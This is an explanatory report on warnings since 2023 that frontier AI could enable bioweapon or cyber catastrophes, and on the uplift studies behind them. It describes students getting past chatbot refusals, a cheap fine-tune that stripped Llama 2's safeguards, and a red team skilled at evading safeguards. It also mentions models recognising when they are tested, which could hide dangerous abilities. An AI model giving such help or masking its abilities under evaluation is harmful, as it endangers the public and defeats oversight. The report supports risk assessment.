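# Warnings of AI catastrophe within a few years: the claims made since 2023 and the evidence for them

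## What the warnings claim and what would count as evidence

Since 2023, AI executives, government advisers and researchers have warned that artificial intelligence could help cause mass casualties, or damage on a comparable scale, within a few years. The warnings are about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most concern biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model might coach someone through making and releasing a dangerous pathogen. It might also break into computers, or help a person do so, and cause businesses or public services to fail. Some warnings are about deliberate misuse, while others are about AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out many steps on their own and may do damage nobody asked for.

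Many of the warnings came with a time limit, often about two years. Several of those limits have passed, and in September 2026 the time limits shortened to months. How much a passed limit counts against the person who set it depends on what that person had claimed.

### Capability, risk and event

"AI could help terrorists kill thousands of people within two years" can be a capability claim, a risk claim or an event claim.

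A capability claim is a prediction that AI will be able to do something by a certain date. For example, someone might claim that by the end of 2028, a model will be able to coach a person with no laboratory training through growing a harmless virus. Researchers can test this without harming anyone.

A risk claim is a claim that the probability of a catastrophe will rise. Another invented example is that the yearly chance of a deliberately caused epidemic will rise from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 once such a model is on sale. No single test or year of data can settle a claim like this.

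An event claim is a prediction that a catastrophe will happen, for instance that before the end of 2028 terrorists will use AI to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The date, the death count and some proof that AI played a part are enough to judge it.

The event claim can come true only if AI can give the help in question, but that capability may exist for decades without anybody using it to kill. A risk claim can be correct even if no catastrophe follows. In conversation, people switch between these kinds of claim. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a 2026 paper on AI-enabled terrorism for Harvard's Belfer Center, did so in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* in the Harvard Gazette. He saw credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", which is a risk claim. He also said that something will eventually happen, which is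 an event claim that no number of years without a catastrophe can refute, because it has no date.

### How much harm is catastrophic

The word "catastrophic" covers a wide range of harm. The lowest bar in common use comes from American state law. The law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under its further conditions, expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or has escaped its developer's or user's control.

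The threshold of 50 people is arbitrary. New York's original law set it at 100 or more, and legislators lowered it to more than 50 to bring the law closer to California's, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois used California's law as a model for the frontier AI law it passed in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

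Biosecurity forecasters use a far higher threshold. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions, asked experts about an epidemic of human origin that kills more than 100,000 people. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) set the threshold higher still in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which gave 272 AI experts a scale on which "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

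The expert survey's threshold is 20,000 times as high as the state laws' in number of victims, but only 100 times as high in money. The choice of threshold therefore matters most for cyberattacks, which can destroy a great deal of property without killing anyone. If an AI agent destroyed $2 billion worth of data on its own, the loss would be a catastrophe under California's definition, but it would fall far short of the survey's threshold and be outside the scope of the epidemic forecast. Saeri and colleagues concede that even within their scale, different kinds of harm at the same level may not be equivalent. A claim that catastrophe has a 10% chance means little without the threshold and the number of years.

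### From capability to harm

A model that could help with a mass-casualty attack harms nobody unless several other things happen. Someone has to want to carry out such an attack, get hold of a suitable model, obtain dangerous help from it and understand the answers. The plan then has to work in practice with the skill and equipment the attacker has, and the harm has to spread far enough to pass whatever threshold is in use. Meanwhile, police look for plotters, software makers repair flaws, and health agencies detect and contain outbreaks.

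Developers mostly intervene at the point where the attacker turns to the model. They build in safeguards, measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring of users. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are harder to protect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by over 100 experts, points out that developers cannot recall these models after release and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. When an AI agent does damage of its own accord, no human attacker starts the chain. The danger then depends on whether the model tends to act harmfully and whether its operators have given it the access to do so.

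The fullest attempt to put numbers on the biological chain comes from Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the research institute GovAI. It deals only with "lone wolves", individuals or tiny groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti estimates six quantities:

- how many people there are with a given level of training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
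- what share the authorities or other obstacles would stop
- what share would try in a given year
- how often an attack would take off as an epidemic
- how many people such an epidemic would kill

Righetti then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it helps attackers draw up plans that an expert panel finds satisfactory. In this scenario, the number of people able to carry out the engineering rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic rises roughly sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%. This rise is smaller partly because most of the newly able people come from groups that Righetti thinks are much less likely to try. The 90% range around the 1% estimate is wide, from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end is no higher than the central estimate without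 AI.

Forecasters also expect the risk of an outbreak to rise by less than people's success in the laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future laboratory trial found that AI made people five times as successful.

The cyber version of the chain has much the same parts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. They estimated the yearly damage from nine types of attack, both with little or no AI and with AI at the level of late 2025. The estimate with AI was higher for seven of the nine, and no single factor accounted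 for the increase. AI can make an attack more likely to succeed, allow more attacks, or let attackers reach richer and better defended victims. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they published so that experts could see where they disagree.

They also criticize current practice. AI companies generally use capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. Companies can respond to a threshold without anyone having estimated the risk, so nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. That criticism seems right, although the width of Righetti's ranges shows why companies have found capability easier to measure than risk.

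### Laboratory work and software

The two kinds of attack differ greatly in what it takes to carry out a plan. A biological attack requires materials, equipment and a wet lab, where people do physical biological work. It also requires tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to pass on in writing. Experts, meaning people with doctoral-level training in the field, often have this knowledge, but novices, who have little or no laboratory experience, do not. A flawless written answer may be of little use to someone who cannot tell that a culture has gone wrong. It is unclear how much these obstacles still protect the public, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the remaining effect of material barriers as difficult to assess.

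Much of a cyberattack, by contrast, takes place in software. The attacker looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in a program, and then needs an exploit, a working method of using that flaw to break in. An AI agent can do both. It can run its code, read the error message and try again within seconds, while a biologist may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A good score on a realistic computer test therefore demonstrates more of the steps needed for a successful intrusion than a good score on biology questions does for an epidemic.

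Physical injury is harder to cause through a cyberattack. An intruder usually has to reach operational technology, the computers that run equipment such as pumps, turbines and refrigeration, and then get past the engineers and safety devices that can stop a wrong command from causing an accident.

### Uplift

Much of the argument about AI and weapons concerns uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with only the internet and other ordinary resources. Suppose 40 out of 100 students complete a laboratory task with an AI model, and 38 out of another 100 complete it with a search engine and a textbook. The uplift is two percentage points. If only five in the second group had completed it, the uplift would be 35 points, even though the result with AI would be the same.

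California's law includes a version of this comparison. It excludes risks from information that a model gives if the same information is publicly accessible, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model of this kind. The exclusion deals with single facts, and it is less clear how it applies to a model that acts as a tutor by selecting the relevant facts, putting them in order and explaining what went wrong in the lab, which a library cannot do.

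The way an author reports uplift can also change how large it seems. If the success rate rises from 1% to 5%, the author can correctly call it a fivefold increase or an increase of four percentage points. The implications for public safety depend on how many people are in a position to try.

The term "uplift" has no agreed definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several that conflict. The research organisation RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, and the UK's AI Safety Institute for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, has used it for the difference between one model version and the next. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests that the idea becomes clearer once researchers specify the attacker. For a lone, low-skilled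 person with little money, uplift might mean being able to finish a procedure with poor supplies and no new equipment. That measure would be useless for a trained virologist, who may be able to finish without AI and would gain mainly in speed or ambition.

It is getting harder to keep AI out of the comparison group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological danger, notes that search engines now have AI built in and that more and more online text comes from AI. Participants who are supposed to work without AI may get its help indirectly, or may cheat, particularly where there is a bonus for success. Either would make the measured uplift too small. Anthropic responded by defining the comparison as the online resources of 2023. That isolates the effect of AI better, but it no longer matches the resources an attacker would have today.

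### Ranking the evidence

One way to rank the evidence is by how much of the chain from capability to harm it shows. By that measure, real incidents come first, followed by laboratory trials, planning exercises and benchmarks. Forecasts come last because they contain no new observations.

An incident involves a real attacker, target and defences, so a successful attack proves that every step can work, at least once and at that scale. Incidents are poor evidence of how often such attacks succeed, because victims and attackers keep quiet and investigators may not be able to tell whether AI made a difference. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites an OECD monitor of press reports that recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025. It warns that changes in press coverage and collection methods affect these totals. Even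 a large number of voice-cloning frauds would not be evidence about whether AI could help cause an epidemic. On catastrophic risks, the document finds little real-world experience to draw on and relies mainly on capability tests and expert judgement.

A laboratory trial randomly assigns people to work with or without AI and compares how well they perform laboratory tasks. Random assignment lets researchers conclude that AI caused a difference. The trial still leaves out intent, release, spread and defence, and participants do not make a weapon, for legal and ethical reasons. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as information about one configuration of people, task and model. A trial of novices using last year's model provides little evidence about experts using this year's. If the trial is small, a finding of "no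 significant difference" may mean that AI did not help, or that there were too few participants to detect the benefit.

In a planning exercise, teams act as attackers and write a plan, some with AI and some without, and specialists grade the plans. These exercises test whether AI helps people think through an operation, but not whether the plan would work in a real laboratory or whether a supplier would become suspicious.

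A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that a model usually completes alone. Benchmarks are cheap to run, repeatable, and the best way to track progress across models. They can settle a narrow claim about capability, but they are weak evidence of danger because they don't test whether a person could act on the model's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. Tests often leave out the complications of real tasks and so overstate what the model can do, but models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed.

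Forecasts depend on all of the above, plus the forecaster's judgement. Their advantage is that they give a probability for the catastrophe itself, which is what a risk claim is about. Some of the best come from superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, though that record comes from questions that resolved within a reasonable time. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, rather than as calibrated frequencies. Nine cybersecurity experts who gave estimates to Murray and colleagues differed far more over quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than over the chances of success.

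Forecasters can also assign probabilities only to events that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible catastrophes into those already observed, those imagined but not yet observed, and those nobody has imagined. They warn against inferring future risks only from past experience, and propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters price them. They expect this to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because an implausible story becomes less convincing when its author has to spell out each step.

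### What two quiet years can show

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the yearly chance of an epidemic of human origin with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities. Suppose that one of these two rates is the true one and that it stays the same from year to year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in two years is one minus the chance of two quiet years in a row:

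- at 0.3% a year: 1 − 0.997² = 0.006, or about 0.6%
- at 1.5% a year: 1 − 0.985² = 0.030, or about 3.0%

An observer who gives each rate a 50% chance would learn very little from two years without a catastrophe. Two such years have a 99.4% chance under the lower rate and a 97.0% chance under the higher one, so the probability of the lower rate would rise only to 0.994 / (0.994 + 0.970), or about 50.6%. It would take about 57 years without a catastrophe to make the lower rate twice as likely as the higher one, and more than 240 to reach 95% confidence in it. A single catastrophe would have a much larger effect, raising the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 83%.

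Two years without a catastrophe would count heavily against a confident prediction of one in that period. Suppose an observer trusts two forecasters equally, and one puts the chance of catastrophe within two years at 90% while the other puts it at 3%. If no catastrophe occurs in that time, the observer should place only about 9% of their confidence in the first forecast and 91% in the second. If the first forecaster had said that catastrophe was certain, the claim would be false.

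The threshold also matters because smaller disasters are more common, so years without one are stronger evidence about their rate. Suppose two rival estimates put the yearly chance of an incident with more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage at 20% and 40%, and we initially consider them equally likely. Two years without such an incident would raise the probability that the lower estimate is correct from 50% to 64%.

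If the rarest and worst outcomes haven't happened, that is consistent both with the warnings and with the view that they were overblown, so waiting to see whether they happen is not a practical policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this sort of problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive proof may leave the public exposed. Evidence about the earlier steps toward a catastrophe arrives sooner. When the Forecasting Research Institute showed forecasters the results of a laboratory trial that tested how much AI helps novices, most of them slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together.

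## 2023: warnings of danger within two or three years

At the end of May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, AI executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not say when this might happen. Within two months, an adviser to the British government and the head of an AI company each gave a timeframe for a more limited danger, that people would use AI to carry out biological attacks or cyberattacks.

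### Clifford's interview

Matt Clifford was advising the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on a new government taskforce for AI models. On 5 June 2023 a TalkTV interviewer asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. "I think it is not zero," he answered. He then returned to biological weapons and cyberattacks, which he said "could kill many humans – not all humans". He said this danger would come "simply from where we would expect models to be in two years' time". The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* gives the full quotations.

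Clifford's two-year remark was about weapons. He associated extinction with machines more intelligent than people, and he placed a two-year timescale for building them at the "bullish end of the spectrum".

Much of the coverage conflated the two. The National's *AI systems could kill many humans in two years without regulation* (2023) described AI systems themselves becoming powerful enough to kill. The business site Verdict told readers that society might have just two years to save the world, and misquoted Clifford's "not zero" as "zero". The IET, a British engineering institution, reported that Clifford then said the headlines did not reflect his views. In a tweet that Verdict quoted, he called the risks real and said there was "a lot of nuance" to communicate, but did not withdraw the sentence about two years.

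He had also told TalkTV that people could use AI "today" to create new recipes for biological weapons or launch large-scale cyberattacks, a claim that attracted less attention. He was more cautious in November, when he gave evidence to members of Parliament after organising an international summit on AI safety. In the transcript, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), he said it was an open question whether anyone could use the models to execute a large-scale cyberattack or to plan a biological attack from start to finish. He called the risk from existing models "relatively low". He was concerned about the models due in 2024, which he expected to cost 10 to 100 times as much to develop. The November evidence is probably the better guide to what he thought, because he was answering detailed questions, whereas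 TalkTV had asked him for a percentage on live television.

### Amodei's extrapolation

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave the US Senate a much fuller argument on 25 July 2023. (Clifford later went to work for Anthropic, and in September 2026 he gave up the chair of a public research agency because of the new job.) Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, reasoned as follows:

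1. Some of the steps in causing harm with biology require specialist knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks.
2. The AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".
3. AI was improving at a fast and predictable rate.
4. A "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems expected in two to three years therefore suggested a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to fill in all the missing pieces.
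5. Many more people would then have the technical ability to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

Amodei's prediction applied only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left this condition out of the shorter version he delivered aloud, which is in the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). A fair test of the claim needs a model without safeguards, because if a model on sale in 2026 refuses to help, that may only mean that its safeguards work.

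Amodei's evidence about existing models came from six months of work with biosecurity experts. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the day after the hearing, reports that the experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of a model. They used a version without the monitoring that Anthropic used on its public product. The model rarely gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level in most areas, but it often did in some. Larger models did better. Anthropic thought that, compared with the internet alone, a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work and make new tasks possible. It judged both effects "likely small today" but growing fairly fast.

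Only a small circle of people could check this, because Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive. Amodei offered senators private briefings and said the officials and research institutes he had already briefed all found the results "disquieting". Anthropic had not yet measured how much faster a person could work with a model than with a search engine, and listed that as a "very important experiment" for the future. Its comparison with the internet therefore rested on the judgement of experts who had used the model.

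Amodei gave public figures for the pace of progress. He measured the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He said the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates multiply power by roughly 6 to 20 each year. At the low end, that is a 32-fold increase after two years, and at the high end, 8,000-fold after three.

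These numbers make it plausible that models would improve a great deal, but they aren't enough to predict a date. They measure what goes into a model, and Amodei did not say publicly how much more a model had to improve to supply the missing steps. In his evidence to Parliament, Clifford agreed that more investment produces more capable models, but said that neither governments nor developers could tell in advance what a new model could do in a specific field. If he was right, "two to three years" was an informed guess about biology, though it was based partly on a much firmer trend in computing.

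There is still a reason to take the guess seriously. Anthropic pointed out that causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information. If a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right 80% of the time, and the user cannot spot or correct errors, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 95% per step it is about 60%, and at 99% about 90%. A model can therefore go from nearly useless to quite dependable on the whole task while its score on each step rises by less than 20 percentage points. This is also why a model that answers most questions correctly may still be of little help to a beginner.

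### Bengio on time

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, testified at the same hearing. He had once expected human-level AI, meaning systems that match or surpass people at most cognitive tasks, to take between a few decades and a century. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he shortened that estimate to between a few years and a couple of decades. He found a five-year timeline particularly worrying because scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably need longer to prepare.

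He considered deliberate misuse already possible with the systems of 2023 and likely to become easier. As one example, he said that people without expertise had coaxed GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, into giving advice on designing pandemic-grade pathogens.

Others at the hearing and in the press shortened the timescale. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said in his opening remarks that "a number of" the witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that Amodei feared such weapons "in as little as two years". Two years is the early end of Amodei's range, so a reader who relied on that figure would have judged his warning overdue a year too soon.

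### Two exercises at MIT

Bengio's example came from a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Soice, Rocha and colleagues describe in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023). Three groups of three or four students with no technical background in the life sciences had an hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses, outlined how laboratories produce them and directed the students to published methods. Two groups were occasionally refused but got past the refusals, and the third was never refused.

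Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic viruses widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such viruses. This conclusion goes well beyond what happened in the classroom, where nobody did any laboratory work and the students ran out of time before they could ask a chatbot to take them through a procedure. The researchers call it a qualitative classroom exercise rather than a rigorous experiment, and they based the paper on what each group reported at the end of the hour. They accept that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, but they attribute this mainly to the lack of publicly known viruses that would be likely to spread, and less to the chatbots' weaknesses. The exercise does establish that beginners could find the relevant scientific literature very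 quickly.

Two of the same researchers took part in a larger exercise later in 2023 that addressed Amodei's condition about guardrails. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people to seek help from two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2. (A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves.) One version had its original safeguards. The other had extra training to remove them, which cost about $200, compared with millions for the original training.

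The participants ranged from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They had one to three hours to try to learn how to obtain an influenza virus from a past pandemic, a virus the researchers chose because most people now have some immunity to it. The participants played bioterrorists who stated their intentions openly. The researchers had them do this because Llama 2's safeguards were poor at detecting disguised requests, but the model almost always refused blatant ones, so it could stand in for a future model that recognised every dangerous request. The altered version nearly always tried to answer.

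None of the 17 participants obtained enough information to get hold of the virus, although one came very close. Invented facts and references in the model's answers wasted much of their time. When a participant missed something essential, the researchers asked the altered model about it themselves, and each time it could supply the answer. But the researchers had already worked out the possible routes and knew what to ask, so this is weak evidence of how far a novice would get alone.

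Gopal and colleagues concluded from this that if a later model knows enough to help someone obtain a pandemic virus, and if anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards from published weights, then publishing that model will spread the ability, however good its original safeguards were. The exercise is good evidence that users could remove safeguards, at least from Llama 2. The premise that later models would know enough is the same extrapolation Amodei made, and an exercise with 17 people using a 2023 model could not test it. The researchers proposed making developers who release weights legally liable for catastrophes above a set threshold and requiring them to carry insurance.

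### The objections and the replies

Neither exercise included a group that used only the internet, so neither could measure uplift. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made this a central complaint in *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The writer checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper on open models and found no good evidence in any. The best were Anthropic's statements, which depended on data that no outsider could see. The others, in the writer's view, all went back to a single experiment without a control group.

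Some of the researchers' colleagues largely agreed. In the discussion under *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation where several of the MIT researchers worked, accepted that none of the papers showed that existing models increased the risk. A co-author of the hackathon study conceded that a comparison with Google would have made it more rigorous, but stood by the argument about future models.

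Gopal and colleagues had tried to answer part of the objection in advance. They argued that a chatbot acts as a tutor, and that a plan that looks easy is more likely to tempt someone. They didn't claim that the model revealed anything unobtainable elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) adds that a chatbot can bring up points that a user would not know to ask about. One hypothesis is that the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, failed because its lead scientist, a trained virologist, confused a bacterium with the toxin it produces. A good tutor might have corrected that mistake. But the paper leaves open whether the models of 2023 taught such subjects any better than a search engine did.

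Other critics doubted that information was the main obstacle. A commenter with a degree in molecular biology argued on LessWrong that the barriers to making a biological weapon are mostly practical, and that a would-be attacker would learn more from an undergraduate course, which also provides equipment. The hackathon gives this some support, since several participants learned that the plan would be feasible for someone with suitable wet-lab skills. The hackathon author replied that a tutor is most useful during practical work, because new members of a laboratory keep asking senior colleagues how to check whether a step has worked, and a chatbot could answer many of those questions. This is a reasonable account of how AI might pass on some tacit knowledge, but in 2023 nobody on either side had tested it in a laboratory.

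The secrecy caused a separate argument. The SecureBio employee pointed out that biosecurity researchers often hold evidence that would be dangerous to publish, and admitted that withholding it makes their mistakes harder to catch. 1a3orn answered that an organisation asking for laws on the basis of secret information should invite trusted opponents to examine that information, and pay them for their time. That would have been a sensible way to handle Anthropic's findings. Briefing officials is a weaker check, because few would have the expertise or the motive to look for flaws.

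### What kind of claim, and by when

| Source | Claim | Kind | When it could be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford | Models expected in two years could create threats that kill many people | Capability | June 2025 |
| Amodei | Without safeguards, there is a substantial risk that AI will be able to supply every missing step | Capability | July 2025 to July 2026 |
| Amodei | More people will be able to attack, which is a grave threat to US security | Risk | The same period, but only through estimates |
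| Bengio | Human-level AI may arrive within a few years to two decades | Capability | July 2028 for the five-year case, 2043 for the longest |
| Soice and colleagues | Chatbots will put pandemic viruses within reach of untrained people once scientists identify suitable ones | Capability | No date |
| Gopal and colleagues | Publishing the weights of more capable models will spread the ability to obtain such viruses | Capability | No date |

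No one in the table predicted that a catastrophe would happen by a particular date. The headlines about Clifford came closest to such a prediction, and he disowned them. Reaching July 2026 without an epidemic would therefore not prove any of them wrong.

The two dated warnings are also vague. Clifford did not say how many people he meant by "many", and Amodei gave no figure for a "substantial risk". A 30% chance, for example, could have been a correct estimate even if the capability never appeared. The most useful evidence would be measurements of how much a model without safeguards helps novices. Researchers began publishing controlled comparisons with the internet in 2024.

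## 2024: the first controlled tests of AI help with biological attacks

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study with a comparison group, which the 2023 exercises had lacked. RAND had teams plan biological attacks with and without AI. OpenAI asked biologists and students questions about making a biological weapon and let half the participants use GPT-4. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from AI, and sceptics cited both as evidence that the warnings were overstated. Companies have long since replaced the models involved, but the studies still matter because they shaped the argument for the next two years and their results were easy to misread.

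### RAND's attack plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND planning exercise with 12 teams of three. A typical team had a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to working with AI models. Across four scenarios, the teams played attackers ranging from a doomsday cult seeking global catastrophe to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others also had one of two AI models, which RAND did not name. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

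Four judges with expertise in biology and four with expertise in security scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They then met for two days, heard the reasons for the highest and lowest scores, and could change their own. RAND combined the biological and operational scores into a "viability" score by multiplying them and taking the square root. A plan with a 2 and an 8 gets 4 this way, instead of the ordinary average of 5. The lower score reflects that an attack is unlikely to work if either part of the plan is very weak.

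Plans written with the internet alone averaged 3.52 points, and plans written with AI averaged 3.30. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Teams with the first model did slightly better than the internet-only teams and teams with the second did worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan scored in the range that RAND labelled satisfactory.

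The chat logs suggest why the models helped so little. Users of the first model went back to Google because it refused to answer many detailed questions. The second model answered more freely, but its users lost time checking its answers. One team said its model saved time but offered nothing beyond the published literature.

RAND also ran three extra teams. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI. Both had access to a model, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. The third team was skilled at getting round AI safeguards but had no background in biology or operations, and it scored highest, at 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attribute this to careful reading of scientific papers, not to the model. The score is somewhat inflated, because only four judges marked the plan and they skipped the joint discussion, which had lowered the other plans'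 scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, who was on a team seems to have mattered far more than whether it had access to AI.

The report concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help plan a biological attack. It also said that the results could not rule out a risk, and that nobody had measured how far the task exceeded the models' abilities. RAND's publicity was less careful. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND had announced that AI did not increase the risk of an attack, although the study had tested only the writing of plans.

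### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial with a narrower task. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind a chatbot.) The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional wet-lab experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet.

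Participants worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so nobody could combine the answers into a working recipe. Specialists from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, designed the tasks and marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. They gave each answer up to ten points for accuracy, which meant including the key steps, and up to ten for completeness, which meant including the details needed to carry them out.

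With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness, while students scored 0.25 and 0.41 higher. OpenAI judged none of these gains statistically significant and described them as "at most a mild uplift". GPT-4 did not save time or make the answers more inventive. The gains in completeness may partly reflect how much text models produce, because a person searching the web may find a detail and not write it down.

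OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material the internet-only participants found. Because a quick search could already find step-by-step methods and bioterrorism was still rare, it inferred that laboratory access and specialist skill were more likely to be the main obstacles. That supports the critics who had doubted in 2023 that a lack of information was holding attackers back.

### Refusals, time and expertise

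The two studies tested different things, so their results can't simply be added together as two failures to find an effect. RAND's teams used models with their safeguards in place, so its result reflects the combined effect of the models and their refusals. OpenAI gave its experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. Only that expert group comes close to the condition in Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony, which was about AI without adequate guardrails.

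OpenAI's students, however, had the standard GPT-4, and some spent a lot of time trying to get round its refusals. A rough automated search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. Experts' accuracy improved more than three times as much as students', but it is impossible to tell from this trial whether that was because they understood the answers better or because their version of the model gave them more information. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

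The tests also differed in how long people worked. Each three-person RAND team could spend a total of 240 hours, while the typical OpenAI participant finished all five tasks in about three. RAND's judges assessed whether a whole plan was coherent. OpenAI's judges marked separate answers, and a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps that depended on it. Walsh noted that someone who made one early mistake could therefore score about the same as someone who had found almost nothing.

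Walsh also saw a problem with who pays for such research. A company that tests its own product has an apparent conflict of interest, but an outside institute may not be able to get a version of the model that has no safeguards.

### The dispute over the correction

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. If they run ten independent tests at that standard for effects that do not exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To reduce that risk, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of ten tests has to meet a standard of 0.5%.

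OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on every measure, for each task and each group, and applied this correction. A footnote added that the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had looked only at total accuracy, which would have required no correction. OpenAI did not say which group it meant, but it was presumably the experts, who had gained much more.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in his newsletter that the footnote contained the real result. He wrote that the correction is meant for researchers who test many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, while this study had the obvious hypothesis that a model makes people more accurate. He added that experts with GPT-4 had done better on all five tasks, and that the chance of five coins all coming up tails is only 1 in 32.

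Marcus is right that overall accuracy was the natural thing to test, and that the correction made a real effect harder to detect. His coin comparison is weak, though, because the same people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few better researchers, it could have come out ahead on every one. OpenAI also reported five measures for two groups, and picking out the largest gain afterwards is a mild form of the practice the correction guards against. The trial is best read as suggestive evidence that GPT-4 without refusals gave experts some help with written questions.

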